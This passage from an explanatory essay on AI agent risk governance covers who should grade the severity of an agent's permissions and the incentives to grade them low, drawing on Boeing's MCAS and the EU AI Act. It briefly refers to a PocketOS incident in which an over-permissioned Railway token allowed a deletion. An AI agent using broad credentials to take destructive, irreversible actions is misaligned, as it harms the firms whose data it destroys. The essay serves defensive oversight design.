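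The deployer is best placed to assign the level, because severity depends on its data, its credentials and its ability to recover. But it needs help to do this well. The service provider should disclose the worst effect of each command and the full authority of each token. The host maker should identify which checks it enforces in code and which are only instructions to the model. The model developer should give notice before it replaces a version, so that the deployer has time to repeat its trials.

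Some of the responsibility should also fall on whoever controls the tool. PocketOS could have stored the token more carefully, but only Railway could add a delay to its deletion command. That delay protects every Railway customer, including those who never carry out a hazard assessment.

### The incentive to choose a lower class

Whoever assigns the level usually also pays for the evidence. If the purchasing firm rated a single payment as minor instead of major, it would need 3,000 trials instead of 300,000 and would save nearly $30,000 on simulated payments. With six new model versions a year, the annual saving would be about $178,000.

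The other companies have incentives too. If a tool's author labels it read-only, users may see fewer prompts and find the tool more convenient. A host maker can make its agent seem more capable by having it interrupt users less often. Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to set up a Railway token gave it more access than the work required.

Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the 737 MAX similar to its predecessor. KNKT explains that MCAS was needed partly so that pilots moving from the earlier model wouldn't require simulator training. From March 2016, when it raised the limit on MCAS, Boeing also proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual. This doesn't prove that Boeing chose the class to save money, and FAA guidance supported Boeing's assumptions about pilots. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the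 FAA. These employees were also expected to try to resolve problems internally before taking them to FAA engineers.

The panel recommended that manufacturers have a safety team that is independent of the designers and has authority to influence the design. A large firm could do something similar by having its security or audit staff assign the levels, instead of the team that wants to launch the agent. A second assessor could grade each permission without seeing the first grade, and the higher grade would stand until the two assessors resolved the difference.

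A company as small as PocketOS may have nobody to spare for this. It could instead adopt a rule that any unassessed permission gets the class of the worst action its credentials allow. This removes the reward for skipping the assessment, because the company can get a lower class only by showing that it is justified or by restricting the credentials.

The law currently does little to counter these incentives. The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use, and its duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply. An AI system that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk even if it can only read their files, while an agent that buys packaging normally isn't, even if its shell access would let it destroy the firm's records. The firm could therefore change its agent's legal class by having it screen applicants, without granting any new permission. Giving the agent production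 credentials instead would make the worst outcome catastrophic without changing its legal class.
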